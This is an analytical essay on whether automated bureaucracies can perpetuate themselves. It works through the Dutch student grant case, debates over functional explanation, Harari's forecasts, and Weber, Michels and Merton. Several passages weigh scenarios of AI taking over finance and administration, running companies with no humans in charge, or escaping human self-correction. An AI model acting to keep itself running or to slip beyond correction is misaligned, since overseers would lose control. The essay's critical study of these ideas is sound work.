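# Whether automated bureaucracies can keep themselves going independently of human purposes

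## What it would mean for an automated bureaucracy to keep itself going

A bureaucracy is an administration that works through written rules, records and offices. Governments, banks, universities and insurance companies all have them. In an automated bureaucracy, software makes or largely determines decisions about people that officials used to make, such as whether a student gets a grant or how large a fine a driver pays. The software may use fixed rules, a statistical model or an AI model. People set these systems up for a purpose, and in government a law usually states it. People have long worried that a bureaucracy could carry on, and even grow, without serving the people it was built to serve, and that worry now extends to automated bureaucracies with hardly any clerks.

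The standard description of bureaucracy comes from the early twentieth-century German sociologist Max Weber. His bureaucracy has offices with fixed duties, a hierarchy in which each office answers to the one above, written files, and general rules that officials apply regardless of whom they are dealing with. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, add that staff are formally employed, have specialised training, are recruited on merit and have long careers with promotion. Weber thought bureaucracy had spread because it was technically superior to the alternatives, and that it was very hard to destroy once established.

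Automation affects these features unevenly. Files become database entries, and rules become program code and are usually stricter than before. Training, careers and merit disappear along with the officials they applied to. Hierarchy survives in altered form, since a superior can no longer check a subordinate's decision if no subordinate made one.

### One grant application, three kinds of office

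*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how the Dutch student grant system changed from one run by individual officials to one in which computers handled nearly everything.

Before the mid-1960s, a student who wanted a grant dealt with an official at the State Student Grants Department. The official judged whether the student was gifted enough and poor enough, and set the amount. If the parents kept a small shop without proper accounts, the official estimated their income. Girls could get less than boys on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The main check was that a line manager had to sign off on the decision. Bovens and Zouridis call this a street-level bureaucracy, after the political scientist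 Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over what those citizens get.

The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print decisions. But automating one step forced it to standardise the step before. Templates for decision letters required fixed categories. Once these were set, the department knew exactly which facts it needed and could standardise how it collected them. By the early 1980s the official only accepted or rejected what the computer proposed, which in practice meant pressing a button. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in elaborate detail, and a new agency, the Informatiseringsbank, employed people to type in the students' forms. In this screen-level bureaucracy, the computer produced the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the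 student lodged an objection.

Around 1996 the agency reorganised again. Students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency received incomes from the tax authorities and personal details from the municipalities through links to them. As a result, even the typists were becoming unnecessary. In the system-level bureaucracy that Bovens and Zouridis saw emerging, no official handles an ordinary case.

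People still work there, however. Some design and maintain the systems or translate the law into them, some manage production, and some staff the help desk and handle complaints and objections. The designers matter most, because somebody has to decide what a vague word in a statute means before a program can apply it. The student grant system contained one such reading of the rules on travel expenses, which the administrative court rejected. Discretion had moved from the official who knew the student to a designer whose decisions applied to thousands of cases at once.

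Bovens and Zouridis confined their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and they thought the change came most easily where the law has an if-then form. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Their case also shows that an agency can automate all of its case handling and still depend on people for the rest of its work.

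### Persisting, drifting and self-perpetuating

When people complain that a bureaucracy has taken on a life of its own, they may mean only that it persists, for whatever reason. They may mean that it has drifted, so that its rules, its measures or its survival have replaced its purpose, which sociologists call goal displacement. Or they may mean that it is self-perpetuating, so that its outputs create the conditions it needs to continue. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

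Persistence is the easiest of the three to show. Dutch student finance outlasted several reorganisations, and the simplest explanation is that successive governments still wanted students to have grants. A scheme may also persist after nobody wants it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa compare such leftovers to the human appendix, which may remain by inertia after whatever once favoured it has gone. One example is a benefit scheme that parliament never got round to repealing.

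The Informatiseringsbank is an example of drift. By the mid-1990s, according to its own management, it had become wholly focused on processing forms, and service to students had suffered. There were many complaints, and staff disliked their work, which had become like a conveyor belt. This dissatisfaction was one of the reasons management redesigned the organisation, so the drift did not protect its existing form. An organisation can also drift and still serve people. The Young Men's Christian Association began with religious goals, but it admitted members of all ages and religions and turned towards exercise and "character development". It moved away from its founders' purpose by attracting people who wanted what it offered.

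Showing that a bureaucracy perpetuates itself requires a stronger kind of evidence, and the tools for it come from an old dispute in sociology about functional explanation. Such an explanation accounts for a thing by what it does. But effects come after causes, so it is unclear how an effect could explain the thing that produced it. Arthur Stinchcombe, an American sociologist, gave the usual answer in *Constructing Social Theories* (1968). He defined a functional explanation as one in which the consequences of an arrangement are an essential part of what causes it. In the standard example, a thermostat, the furnace changes the room's temperature, which in turn switches the furnace on or off.

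In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster avoids the apparent backward causation by looking at repeated actions. An action's consequences cannot explain that same action, but they can make it more likely to happen again. One way is reinforcement, as when an infant cries more because its parents have picked it up when it cried, though it never planned to cry for attention. Another is selection, as when animals that forage well leave more offspring, until nearly the whole population forages that way. Both processes can preserve a practice in offices without anyone intending that result. An agency may keep a practice because it has brought in money, or agencies with that practice may survive while others close.

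Elster nonetheless severely criticised functional explanation in social science. In 1983 he set five conditions for it, which Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa reproduce. The institution must produce an effect. The effect must benefit some group. The people who produce the effect must not intend it. The beneficiaries must not recognise the effect, or at least not its source. The effect must maintain the institution through a feedback loop that passes through the group. Elster mainly complained that writers usually assume this loop without demonstrating it.

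Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa accept that complaint but call the conditions about intention and recognition an enormous mistake. They argue that someone notices almost every recurring consequence, and that it is very hard to disprove a benefit that nobody intends or recognises. A loop can therefore be real even when the people in it can see it, as when a contractor knows that a bad system pays its wages and lobbies to keep it.

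The dispute leaves a usable test, which is that an automated bureaucracy perpetuates itself if its effects help cause it to continue in a way that does not depend on satisfying the people it serves. Stinchcombe's definition does not include that last condition, but without it the question would be trivial, because even an ordinary bakery would qualify. Selling bread pays for more flour and so keeps the bakery open, but this is no cause for concern because the money comes from customers who wanted bread.

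In practice, the test consists of two counterfactual questions. The first is whether the system would shrink or close if the effect stopped and everything else stayed the same. If it would not, the effect isn't what sustains it. The second is whether the system would carry on if the effect continued but the people served got nothing they valued. If it would not, its survival still depends on giving them something they value.

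Bovens and Zouridis describe a process that might qualify as self-perpetuating. Once an agency has introduced computers, they argue, pressure grows to centralise the organisation, formalise the law and standardise the work, which in turn encourages further computer systems. None of these steps depends on whether students are better off. The history of the grants fits this account fairly well, from the first templates to the detailed Act of 1986. But the number of applicants was also rising, which would have pushed the department towards standard methods anyway. Students' complaints did reach the managers in the 1990s, though the remedy was a larger and more closely connected computer system. The case is therefore plausible but not proven. The process also sustained automation rather than the agency itself, which changed its name and legal form along the way, so any claim of self-perpetuation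 has to specify whether the agency, the software or the practice is supposed to continue.

Whether a system keeps itself going is a separate question from how it began. Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, describes sequences in which a chance event starts an institutional pattern that then follows a regular course. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes Mahoney on one variety, the self-reinforcing sequence, in which a pattern forms and then reproduces itself over a long period. So a system may entrench itself even if its designers never meant it to. They may have chosen it for good reasons, or for hardly any reason, and the self-reinforcing loop may have formed later.

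Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa leave self-maintaining functions out of their classification because they think the idea belongs to biology. A heart keeps itself going by keeping the animal alive. Societies and organisations have no such clear boundaries, they do not die when someone alters a part, and sociologists who attributed "needs" to them ended up explaining everything by the survival of the whole. Elster goes further and groups functional explanation with conspiracy theories, as a product of the brain's tendency to look for meaning. Both objections seem right up to a point. They rule out the claim that a bureaucracy continues because it wants to survive, but they still allow for a chain of ordinary causes in which, say, a program's output secures next year's budget, provided that someone can document each link.

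### Whose purposes count

The test refers to "the people it serves", which for most systems covers several groups with different interests. A system's official purpose is what the law or its founders say it is for. For the Dutch grants, this was to open higher education to students from all parts of society. The managers of the Informatiseringsbank concentrated in its early years on controlling production. Students presumably wanted the right amount of money and someone to talk to when it was wrong. A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, a program that applies a harsh statute without error fulfils the lawmakers' purpose, even though some claimants lose by it and have a complaint, more with the law than with the program.

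An automated bureaucracy could be "independent of human purposes" in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, it no longer needs to serve the people it was built for to keep going, though it still serves somebody, perhaps its managers or suppliers. In the stronger sense, it would keep going even if it served nobody's purposes. Evidence for the weaker claim is far easier to find.

The British management theorist Stafford Beer offered a way to avoid arguments about purpose with a maxim he used in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw no point in saying that a system exists to do something it constantly fails to do. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults while he waited. The company may have wanted to tie up as little capital as possible in spare parts,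 but Beer, as a customer, saw a system for not supplying them.

The maxim that a system's purpose is what it does is excellent advice about evidence. Anyone who wants to know what a benefits agency is doing should look at its decisions before its mission statement. Taken literally, though, the maxim would rule out this kind of independence by definition, because no system could depart from its purpose. Even an agency that wrongly refused every claim would be fulfilling its purpose. Beer himself allowed that the observer imputes a purpose to a system, which rather undercuts the literal reading.

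Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa take from philosophy a distinction between a thing's role function, which is what it does in a given setting, and its proper function, which is the effect that explains why it is there. Someone may use a kitchen knife to tighten a screw, but that use doesn't explain why people go on making kitchen knives. Beer's maxim covers only role functions. A description of an agency's behaviour, however honest, cannot show whether its treatment of claimants helps to keep the agency going, because that is a question about proper functions.

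### What an administration needs in order to continue

Any loop of this kind has to end in something that the administration would otherwise lack, and there are four such things.

To keep going, an automated bureaucracy needs grounds for acting, money, working capacity and legal authority. The grounds are applications, records, and alleged debts or offences, without which it has no cases. Working capacity once meant mainly clerks and now means software, machines, electricity and the people who look after them. Without legal authority, it could not enforce a fine. In the Dutch student grant system, students and other agencies' databases supplied the grounds, the state supplied the money, designers and computers did most of the work, and the Act of 1986 gave the authority, subject to the courts.

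An administration can obtain each of these through people who benefit when it continues. A minister may defend the budget because the system saves on salaries, and a supplier may keep the software running because the contract pays. These people need not be the ones the system is supposed to serve, so such an arrangement can pass the test for self-perpetuation. But it still depends on somebody's interests, so people can influence it by making its supporters a better offer or changing the rules.

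In principle an administration could also obtain what it needs without people. This has partly happened already for the grounds of action. When the grants computer draws a parent's income from the tax authority's files, no clerk has to ask for it. A statute stays in force without renewal, so legal authority can continue for years unless a court or parliament ends it. Money and working capacity are harder to obtain without people, because somebody has to approve budgets and repair programs, unless AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without approval of each step) take over that work too. An administration needs all four, so one that found its own cases and collected its own revenue would still stop if nobody repaired its software or if a court took away its powers.

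## Harari's account of bureaucracy as an information system

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who writes about long spans of history for general readers. His first international success, *Sapiens*, has sold more than 25 million copies, according to the historian Daniel Immerwahr. Harari has since returned to bureaucracy in *Homo Deus* (2015 in Hebrew, 2016 in English), *Nexus* (2024), an October 2024 essay for the Financial Times, and the 2026 Tanner Lecture on Human Values at Linacre College, Oxford. He treats an administration as an information system, so he asks which records it keeps, who can change them and what happens to people as a result. He explains fairly well why offices become powerful, but says much less about why they last.

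### The field and the clay tablet

In *Beware the AI bureaucrats*, a 2024 Financial Times essay, Harari explains that before writing, you owned a field if your neighbours agreed that it was yours, which they showed by not building on it or harvesting it without your permission. They might accept that only you could farm the land but still deny that you could sell it to foreigners. No king could remember who owned which field in hundreds of remote villages, so it was hard to raise taxes, and without taxes it was hard to maintain soldiers and police.

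About 5,000 years ago, officials in Mesopotamia began pressing signs into clay tablets and keeping the tablets in archives. In Harari's account, owning a field now meant that a tablet named you as its owner, whatever the neighbours thought. With an official tablet, you could enforce your claim in court even if the neighbours had picked fruit there for years and none of them had ever called the land yours. You didn't own the field if no document named you as its owner, even if the whole village regarded it as yours.

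Sales became simpler because an owner could hand over the tablet without asking anyone in the village. But a distant office that issued the tablets could also determine who owned what, and tax the owners accordingly. According to Harari, this made paid armies and large centralised states possible. It also gave great influence to tax collectors, accountants, archivists and lawyers, whom he calls the plumbers of the information network.

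In chapter 3 of *Nexus*, Harari makes the same point about debt. Assyrian merchants spoke of "killing" a loan document, which they did by destroying or marking the tablet once the borrower had paid. A borrower who paid but left the tablet intact still owed the money. The debt also ended if the tablet was destroyed by accident.

In both examples, the clay tablet relied on people to enforce it. A judge had to accept the tablet, and somebody had to make the fruit pickers leave. Ownership still depended on people agreeing, but those people were now officials in a town instead of neighbours in a village. So the examples show control passing from one group of people to another, which is a smaller change than people losing control altogether.

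### From records to categories

People remember stories easily but lists badly, so a kingdom that wants to know who has paid tax has to write the list down and store it where officials can find it again. Founding Fuel's *Nexus*, an outline of Harari's book, reports his view that mythology and bureaucracy are the twin pillars of every large society. Myth persuades strangers that they belong to one kingdom, but the kingdom also needs lists to pay its soldiers.

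Once an archive holds thousands of documents, someone has to decide where each one goes. The word bureaucracy comes from the French *bureau*, a writing desk, and Harari pictures a desk with drawers. Each document must go into a drawer, so officials have to divide the world into as many categories as they have drawers. Most things don't come sorted like that. Someone whose circumstances match none of the boxes on a form has to tick one anyway, and the office then acts on whichever box they ticked.

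The Dutch student grants department went through something similar when it automated its decision letters. This documented case supports, separately from the Mesopotamian evidence, Harari's argument that the need to retrieve information leads bureaucracies to create categories.

Categories can change the things they describe. In *Homo Deus*, Harari gives the example of school marks, which schools introduced to measure how well pupils were learning. Teachers then began teaching pupils to get good marks, which requires somewhat different skills. This is goal displacement, and it doesn't require malice or stupidity. Parents, employers and inspectors rely on marks because they can't directly observe what a child understands.

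Harari doesn't think people should do without offices and lists. One of the heroes of *Nexus* is John Snow, the physician who listed cholera deaths in London in 1854 and traced the outbreak to a water pump. But SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide, quotes Harari as sympathising with people who distrust official documents, because such documents played an important role in his own family's history.

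### Truth against order

Harari's other main idea about information concerns what keeps large groups together. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, he disputes the assumption, common in Silicon Valley, that more information brings more truth, because truth is at a disadvantage against fiction. Anyone who wants to know what happened in ancient Rome must spend years learning Latin and Greek, and may then find that an inscription by Augustus is propaganda. Making up a story about Rome takes no research. The truth also tends to be complicated and is often painful, while a story can be made simple and flattering.

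An organisation nevertheless needs some truth, and also order, meaning that its members keep cooperating. Harari illustrates this with the atom bomb. A country that ignores physics will build a bomb that doesn't explode. But a brilliant physicist cannot build one alone, because she needs miners, engineers, builders and farmers to feed them all, and motivating millions of people takes a shared story or ideology. Harari thinks order usually wins when the two needs conflict, and he observes that nuclear physicists generally take instructions from experts in ideology or theology.

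*Nexus* gives the example of Cher Ami, a carrier pigeon famous for saving a trapped American battalion in the First World War. The historian Frank Blazich found in 2021 that headquarters had learned the battalion's position about twenty minutes before the pigeon arrived, and that the bird may not have been Cher Ami. The heroic version suited the US Army, which wanted good publicity for its Pigeon Service. People repeated it so often that even the survivors came to believe it.

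People building a bomb find out if they are wrong about uranium, because the bomb fails, whereas an army can be wrong about a pigeon without coming to harm. Many errors in an office's files are likewise harmless to the office. If a benefits agency overstates a claimant's income, the claimant goes short, but the agency's budget and legal powers stay the same. Harari is surely right that a network that ignores reality completely will collapse, but an agency can be wrong about the people it deals with for a very long time if it is right about what its survival depends on.

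Harari emphasizes self-correcting mechanisms, his term for the means by which an institution finds and admits its own errors. For a state, these include elections, courts and a free press. Elections depend on the other two, because a government that controls the courts and the press can easily manipulate the vote. In chapter 4 of *Nexus*, he contrasts science with religions that hold a scripture to be infallible. A scientist can make a career by showing that respected colleagues were wrong, whereas believers have no comparable way to revise a text they regard as perfect.

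When an institution corrects itself by publicly admitting its errors, it gives people reasons to doubt it. Leaders who care most about order therefore have a motive to weaken the courts or the press. Harari's main example of the danger is the Soviet Union, where all important information flowed to one centre. The officials there could not process it quickly enough, made bad economic decisions and had no mechanism for correcting them. Some people now think AI could make such a system work by processing what the officials couldn't. Harari replies that AI makes mistakes too, and that a central AI with nobody to correct it would eventually make a terrible one.

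### What computers change

In chapter 6 of *Nexus*, Harari argues that computers can make decisions and pass them to other computers, so chains of administrative decisions no longer have to run through people. A clay tablet could affect another tablet only if a clerk read one and wrote the other, and printing presses, radios and filing cabinets had the same limitation. He therefore counts computers as members of the network, whereas earlier devices only linked its human members.

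Harari imagines a program that writes a false news story and posts it. A second program detects the story and alerts other programs to block it. A third detects this activity, treats it as the start of a political crisis and sells shares, and trading programs elsewhere react to the falling prices. All this could happen within seconds, before any person has noticed. Less dramatic versions already exist in government, such as the Dutch grants agency's link to the tax authority.

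Harari thinks AI goes further than such links. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a short talk, he insists that AI means agency, not automation. He wouldn't call a machine AI if it just makes coffee when someone presses a button. *Wenn Maschinen die Bürokratie erben*, Stino's (2026) German report of the Tanner Lecture, says that Harari counts something as an agent if it makes decisions independently, invents new things, and changes in ways its developers did not foresee, whether or not it is conscious. A chess computer qualifies because it finds strategies that no human player had devised.

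Applied strictly, this definition excludes much of the software that governments use. The Dutch grants computer decided the cases of thousands of students by applying rules that designers had written, without learning or inventing anything. Harari lists loans, university places and prison sentences among the things AIs will decide, but he doesn't say how many of these decisions need an agent in his sense. Fixed rules or a simple statistical model could make quite a few of them. Evidence about the observable effects of automation may therefore reveal little about whether his forecast for AI agents is right, and the reverse may also be true.

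He also explains why software might be powerful in an office but ineffective elsewhere. In the Financial Times essay he imagines a corporate lawyer on the savannah. The lawyer's skills are worthless against a lion, but where people have built a legal system around the savannah, lawyers moving documents can determine whether lions survive. A bureaucracy is an artificial environment in which one narrow skill can have enormous effects. Harari thought the AI of 2024 was much like the lawyer. It could not raise a robot army, but it could be powerful inside a bank or a court without one.

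By the time of the Tanner Lecture, Harari was calling AIs native bureaucrats. He gives his reasons in *'మనిషి గుట్టును' ఏఐ పట్టేసింది!*, the abridged text printed in the Telugu newspaper Sakshi. He argues that no lawyer can remember all of a country's laws and no accountant can remember all of a bank's transactions, but an AI can. He adds that banks, courts and churches consist largely of words, in contracts, statutes, ledgers and scriptures, which software can now handle. He also said in an interview, reported in Business Today's *'There won't be money anymore'*, that humans were born in the forest and AIs in the office.

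Harari cites social media as evidence that the takeover has begun. Newspaper editors used to decide what millions of people would talk about, a job so politically important that Lenin and Mussolini both held it before they ruled countries. Algorithms now do much of that work on Facebook, X and TikTok. The companies gave them the narrow goal of increasing the time users spent on the platform, and according to Harari, they learned that greed, hate and fear served that goal well. He blames the algorithms for a large part of the spread of conspiracy theories, but their share is difficult to measure, and he gives no measurements in the essay.

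In chapter 8 of *Nexus* he adds that computers may create categories of their own. A website's search rank exists only because programs calculate it, yet a shopkeeper's income can depend on it. AI could take this further in finance. Stino reports that in the lecture Harari recalled the complex debt products behind the crisis of 2007 and 2008, which most regulators failed to understand. He asked what would be left of democratic politics if AIs designed financial products that no voter or president could understand. He usually compares people in this position to cows, whose lives depend on a financial system they don't know exists. Such products would seriously hamper self-correction, because people cannot easily correct errors in something they don't understand.

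### How far he says that bureaucracies sustain themselves

Harari argues at length that bureaucracies gain power and distort reality. He seldom argues that they preserve themselves, and readers who attribute that idea to him are mostly combining points he makes for other purposes.

In his Financial Times essay, Harari explains that records allow a king to tax distant villages, and that the taxes pay for soldiers and police. He leaves out the step in which the soldiers and police make people obey the records. If they do, the records help to produce the force that protects them. The arrangement would then be self-perpetuating, because it could continue whether or not the villagers got anything they valued. Harari does not name a kingdom where this whole cycle operated, since his subject in the essay is the influence of clerks.

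*Homo Deus* comes closer in its account of the cities of Sumer, where temples held land, employed workers and made loans in the name of gods such as Enki and Inanna. Harari compares these gods to modern corporations. A god never died and had no heirs to divide the estate, so the temples' property kept growing. This explains well how an institution can outlast any of the people in it. But priests managed the temples and presumably lived off them, and the arrangement depended on people believing in the gods.

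In the Noema interview, Harari describes a fuller loop, in which a government that gains control of the courts and the press can win every election and so keep its control. He says that those at the centre may use their power to accumulate more of it. But a ruler who doesn't want to leave drives this loop, with the administration only as an instrument, so it still serves somebody's purposes, even if they aren't the voters'.

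The European witch hunt is probably the closest example in *Nexus* of a self-perpetuating office. Harari treats it as a bureaucracy with its own experts, manuals and archives. Inquisitors and printers made a living from information about witches, and professional witch-hunters charged towns for their services. Suspects confessed under torture and named others, which gave the hunters new cases. As the files piled up, it became harder to believe that there was nothing in them. The hunts thus produced both income and grounds for acting. But they eventually stopped, and it is unclear how long they would have lasted without demand from villagers, many of whom were terrified of witches and wanted the hunters to come.

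In *The next 50 years*, a public conversation, Harari says that people don't much like bureaucracy but cannot live without it, because it is the basis of human power. Banks and courts, for example, allow millions of strangers to trust one another. On this account, bureaucracies persist because they supply something people want.

The takeover he predicts is therefore a change in who runs the offices, and he mostly assumes that the offices themselves will remain. The German title of Stino's report, which means "When machines inherit the bureaucracy", implies the same, since a thing must outlast its owner to be inherited. Harari also describes people handing over control rather than offices escaping it. Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, a reprint of an article from The Economist, reports that he thinks AI will almost inevitably control finance,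 because people will come to trust systems that understand the economy better than they do.

His certainty also varies. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, a Romanian account of the same interview, quotes him as saying that AIs will take control within ten years but immediately adding that this is not inevitable.

Only one of Harari's scenarios involves an organisation that might serve nobody. In *The next 50 years*, he says that the idea of a company acting by itself has until now been a legal fiction, because human executives, shareholders and employees made all its decisions. If a state granted legal personhood to AIs, a company could hold a bank account, employ people and sue them with no human in charge. Harari says that this would once have been pointless, because such a company couldn't have functioned, but that it is now technically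 possible. His claim is about who could make the company's decisions, not whether it could find customers, pay for its computers or survive a hostile parliament.

### Does he give AI too much agency?

Some of Harari's wording can be criticized for treating software as a person. In the Financial Times essay, he writes that social media algorithms made a "dangerous discovery" and then "deliberately" spread hate. The same events can be described by attributing intentions only to the people at the company. They chose a target, and their software showed different posts to different users, then showed more of whatever had kept people watching. The company left it running because longer visits brought in more money.

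Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, raised a related doubt with Harari some years before *Nexus*. According to Stanford HAI's *The Historian and The Technologist*, she told him that AI was still very nascent and that she was concerned about people overhyping its capabilities. Her doubt about what software can do has held up poorly, but the objection about agency doesn't depend on software being weak. The political scientist Henry Farrell, for example, treats AI as a technology that organises people and applies the same argument to bureaucracy, markets and democracy in *AI as Social Technology*, which draws on a paper he wrote with Cosma Shalizi.

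Harari can partly answer this by pointing to his definition of an agent as something that decides, invents and changes unpredictably. A chess program is an agent in this sense, even though it has no feelings, and he is entitled to use the word that way. But the essay's last line is about agents that take over a system "from within", which requires more than the definition includes. A chess program decides on moves, but it doesn't decide to play chess, and it does nothing to stop its owner from deleting it. Similarly, a system could be superb at deciding cases without having any ability to act to stay in operation.

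The objection weakens his claim about power less. An official who always accepts the computer's proposal has given up the decision, whether or not the computer is an agent. Harari makes this point about war, saying that humans still pull the trigger while AI increasingly selects the targets. By the early 1980s, Dutch grants officials were in roughly this position, formally in charge of decisions that software had in effect already made.

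### Is the history too loose to support the forecast?

*Sapiens* begins about 14 billion years ago, so it has to leave a lot out, and the story of the field is tidier than the evidence from Mesopotamia. Contracts for the sale of land there usually listed witnesses, and judges heard testimony and oaths as well as reading tablets. Documents therefore supplemented the community's memory for a long time before they replaced it, where they replaced it at all.

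The order of events is also in doubt. According to the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat, people in the region were keeping accounts with small clay tokens from about 8000 BCE, thousands of years before anyone wrote. If she is right, administration helped bring about writing at least as much as the reverse. Other research explains early taxation by crops. Grain ripens above ground and all at once, so a tax collector can assess and seize it much more easily than roots, which farmers dig up as they need them. Harari himself dates bureaucracy inconsistently, to about 5,000 years ago in the essay and 5,000 to 10,000 years ago in Business Today's report.

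Harari's treatment of Cher Ami does show that he can handle a good story sceptically when he wants to. His claim that offices have power over people would hold even if everything he says about Mesopotamian clay tablets were wrong. A bank acts on its ledger and a land registry on its register, and a person whose own account differs from the record has to get the record changed.

Harari's forecast has weaker support. His history shows at best that people who controlled documents gained power over people who didn't. It contains no case in which the documents, or any other non-human thing, gained power over all the people involved. His only example of software taking over a human role is social media, where companies still own the software, set its target and collect the revenue. His ten-year figure depends on how quickly AI improves and how willing institutions are to use it, and the history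 of ancient Mesopotamia gives him no special knowledge of either.

### The reply from the Tanner Lecture

Harari uses the lecture to answer critics who say that AI is autonomous only in narrow artificial environments. *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, Video Highlight's summary of the recording, gives their argument that a program that excels at chess would be useless in a jungle, and so will never challenge humanity outside its small domain. Harari replies that every intelligence depends on a particular environment. A human left alone on Mars would die within moments, and human intelligence works only inside a biosphere that other organisms built over four billion years. People have since filled the world with language, data and bureaucracy, and Harari compares AIs living in that environment to fish living in the sea.

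The reply to those critics is a good one. A program that works only in a narrow environment can still do harm if that environment includes the banks, the courts and the tax records. For example, it may refuse someone a mortgage even though it cannot cross a road.

The point that humans also depend on an environment doesn't answer the other two objections. It leaves open whether AI has aims of its own, since a fish and a submarine both work only in water, but only the fish has aims. It also adds nothing to the historical evidence, because it only replaces an analogy about lawyers with one about fish.

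The reply even works against him on the question of whether automated bureaucracies could keep themselves going. In the lecture he compared the spread of data to the time when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which poisoned most of the organisms then alive and later became essential to new ones. Oxygen stays in the air because plants and microbes keep producing it, so animals that breathe it could not survive without them. If AIs live in bureaucracy, the producers in this comparison are the people who run power stations, repair data centres, pass budgets and obey court orders. An AI could be far better than any human at working in that environment and still stop when those people stopped. To sustain itself, it would have to maintain the environment as well. The nearest Harari comes to describing this is the company without humans, which would still need a legislature to grant it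 personhood and courts willing to enforce its contracts.

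## How human-staffed organisations outlive their purposes

Organisations staffed by people were outliving their purposes long before offices had computers. Sociologists and economists have been explaining this since the early twentieth century. Many of their explanations depend on what officials want, such as a secure salary or a bigger department, and so can't simply carry over to an office without officials. Other explanations depend on rules, records or the public's need for a service, and might apply there.

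### Weber on why bureaucracy is hard to destroy

In a chapter reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber gives several reasons for thinking that an established bureaucracy is very hard to destroy. Officials depend on the office for their whole livelihood, so they share an interest in keeping it running. No single official can stop it, because each handles only a small part of the work and takes direction from above.

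The people a bureaucracy governs can't easily do without it. The work takes training and long practice, so if the officials stop working, chaos follows and untrained volunteers struggle to take over. Weber thought this applied equally to private companies.

Weber also pointed to habit. Some followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin hoped to abolish property rights and domination by destroying the public documents that recorded them. Weber called this naive, because people would still be used to following the rules after the documents were gone. He considered this disciplined obedience more important than the files.

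But a bureaucracy that is hard to destroy may be easy to take over and use for a new purpose. On Weber's account, officials serve an office rather than a particular lord, so they will work for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army needs to replace only the top officials. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised to see the ministers he had trained to depend on him carry on as if nothing much had happened.

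Weber thought officials' power came from their knowledge rather than from being indispensable. He wrote to the sociologist Robert Michels in 1906 that slaves had once been far more necessary to the economy than workers were then, and that this had given the slaves no power. Officials, in his view, were trained experts and the ruler an amateur, and they could also keep secrets from him. When Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, his officials ignored them.

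So the same officials who would serve an occupying army could also defeat their own king, depending largely on whether the person at the top could check what they did. But *Max Weber*, a commentary on Weber's theory, stresses that someone at the top must still give a bureaucracy its policy and, if necessary, back it with force.

Weber's argument explains well why bureaucracies persist. It doesn't show that any particular bureaucracy has outlived its purpose, since people may depend on an office because it does its job.

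### Michels and Merton on means that become ends

In *Political Parties* (1911), Michels asked why parties that fought for democracy were so undemocratic inside, drawing mainly on the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged. A mass party can't settle everything in meetings, so it hands the work to full-time officials. These officials run the newspapers, control the funds and learn to negotiate. Most members stay away from meetings and are glad to leave the work to someone else. After some years the leaders are hard to replace, and those who used to be manual workers don't want to go back to the factory.

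Michels argued that the leaders of the German Social Democratic Party had built it as a means to socialism but came to protect it for its own sake. If the party attempted a revolution, the police might close its offices and seize its money, and German socialists remembered the years from 1878 to 1890, when the state had banned their organisations. The leaders therefore avoided anything that might endanger the party. Michels called the underlying tendency towards rule by a few leaders the iron law of oligarchy.

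The law has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two organised parties competed for office and members regularly voted out the one in power. Leaders' caution is also ambiguous evidence, because a leader who sincerely wanted socialism might also try to avoid a ban.

In his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, the American sociologist Robert Merton described how an organisation's goals can be lost even when no leaders are clinging to their posts. An office needs its staff to behave reliably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and rewards them with promotion by seniority and a pension. Officials come to treat the rules as valuable in themselves. This discipline makes the office efficient in ordinary cases, but it also leads officials to apply the rules in cases nobody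 foresaw when the rules were written, even if doing so defeats their purpose.

Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone as a member of Byrd's American expedition.

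This is classic goal displacement, but it explains why organisations drift from their purposes better than why they survive. Rigid officials annoy the public, which gives politicians a reason to reform or close the office, so something else must keep it open.

### Niskanen and Dunleavy on what officials want

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the American economist William Niskanen assumed that senior officials try to get the largest budget they can, because pay, prestige and power tend to rise with it. In his model, the legislature wants the service but has only one supplier, and only the supplier knows what the work costs. The bureau can therefore offer a complete package of services for a fixed sum, and the legislature must accept it or go without.

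Suppose a bureau carries out Q thousand safety inspections, which are worth 20Q − Q² million dollars to the legislature and cost 12Q million. Each extra inspection is worth a little less than the one before. The legislature does best with 4,000 inspections, which are worth $64 million and cost $48 million. But the bureau offers 8,000 inspections for $96 million. They are worth exactly that much, so the legislature is no worse off than with no inspections, and it accepts.

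More generally, if Q inspections are worth aQ − bQ² and cost cQ, the best quantity is (a − c)/2b and the bureau supplies twice that, (a − c)/b. This holds as long as the last inspection is still worth something. Otherwise, the bureau stops at a/2b, where the budget it can obtain is largest.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Legislators can hold hearings, order audits and ask for a smaller package. Niskanen later accepted that officials were more likely to pursue the discretionary part of the budget, which is what is left after paying the minimum cost of the work.

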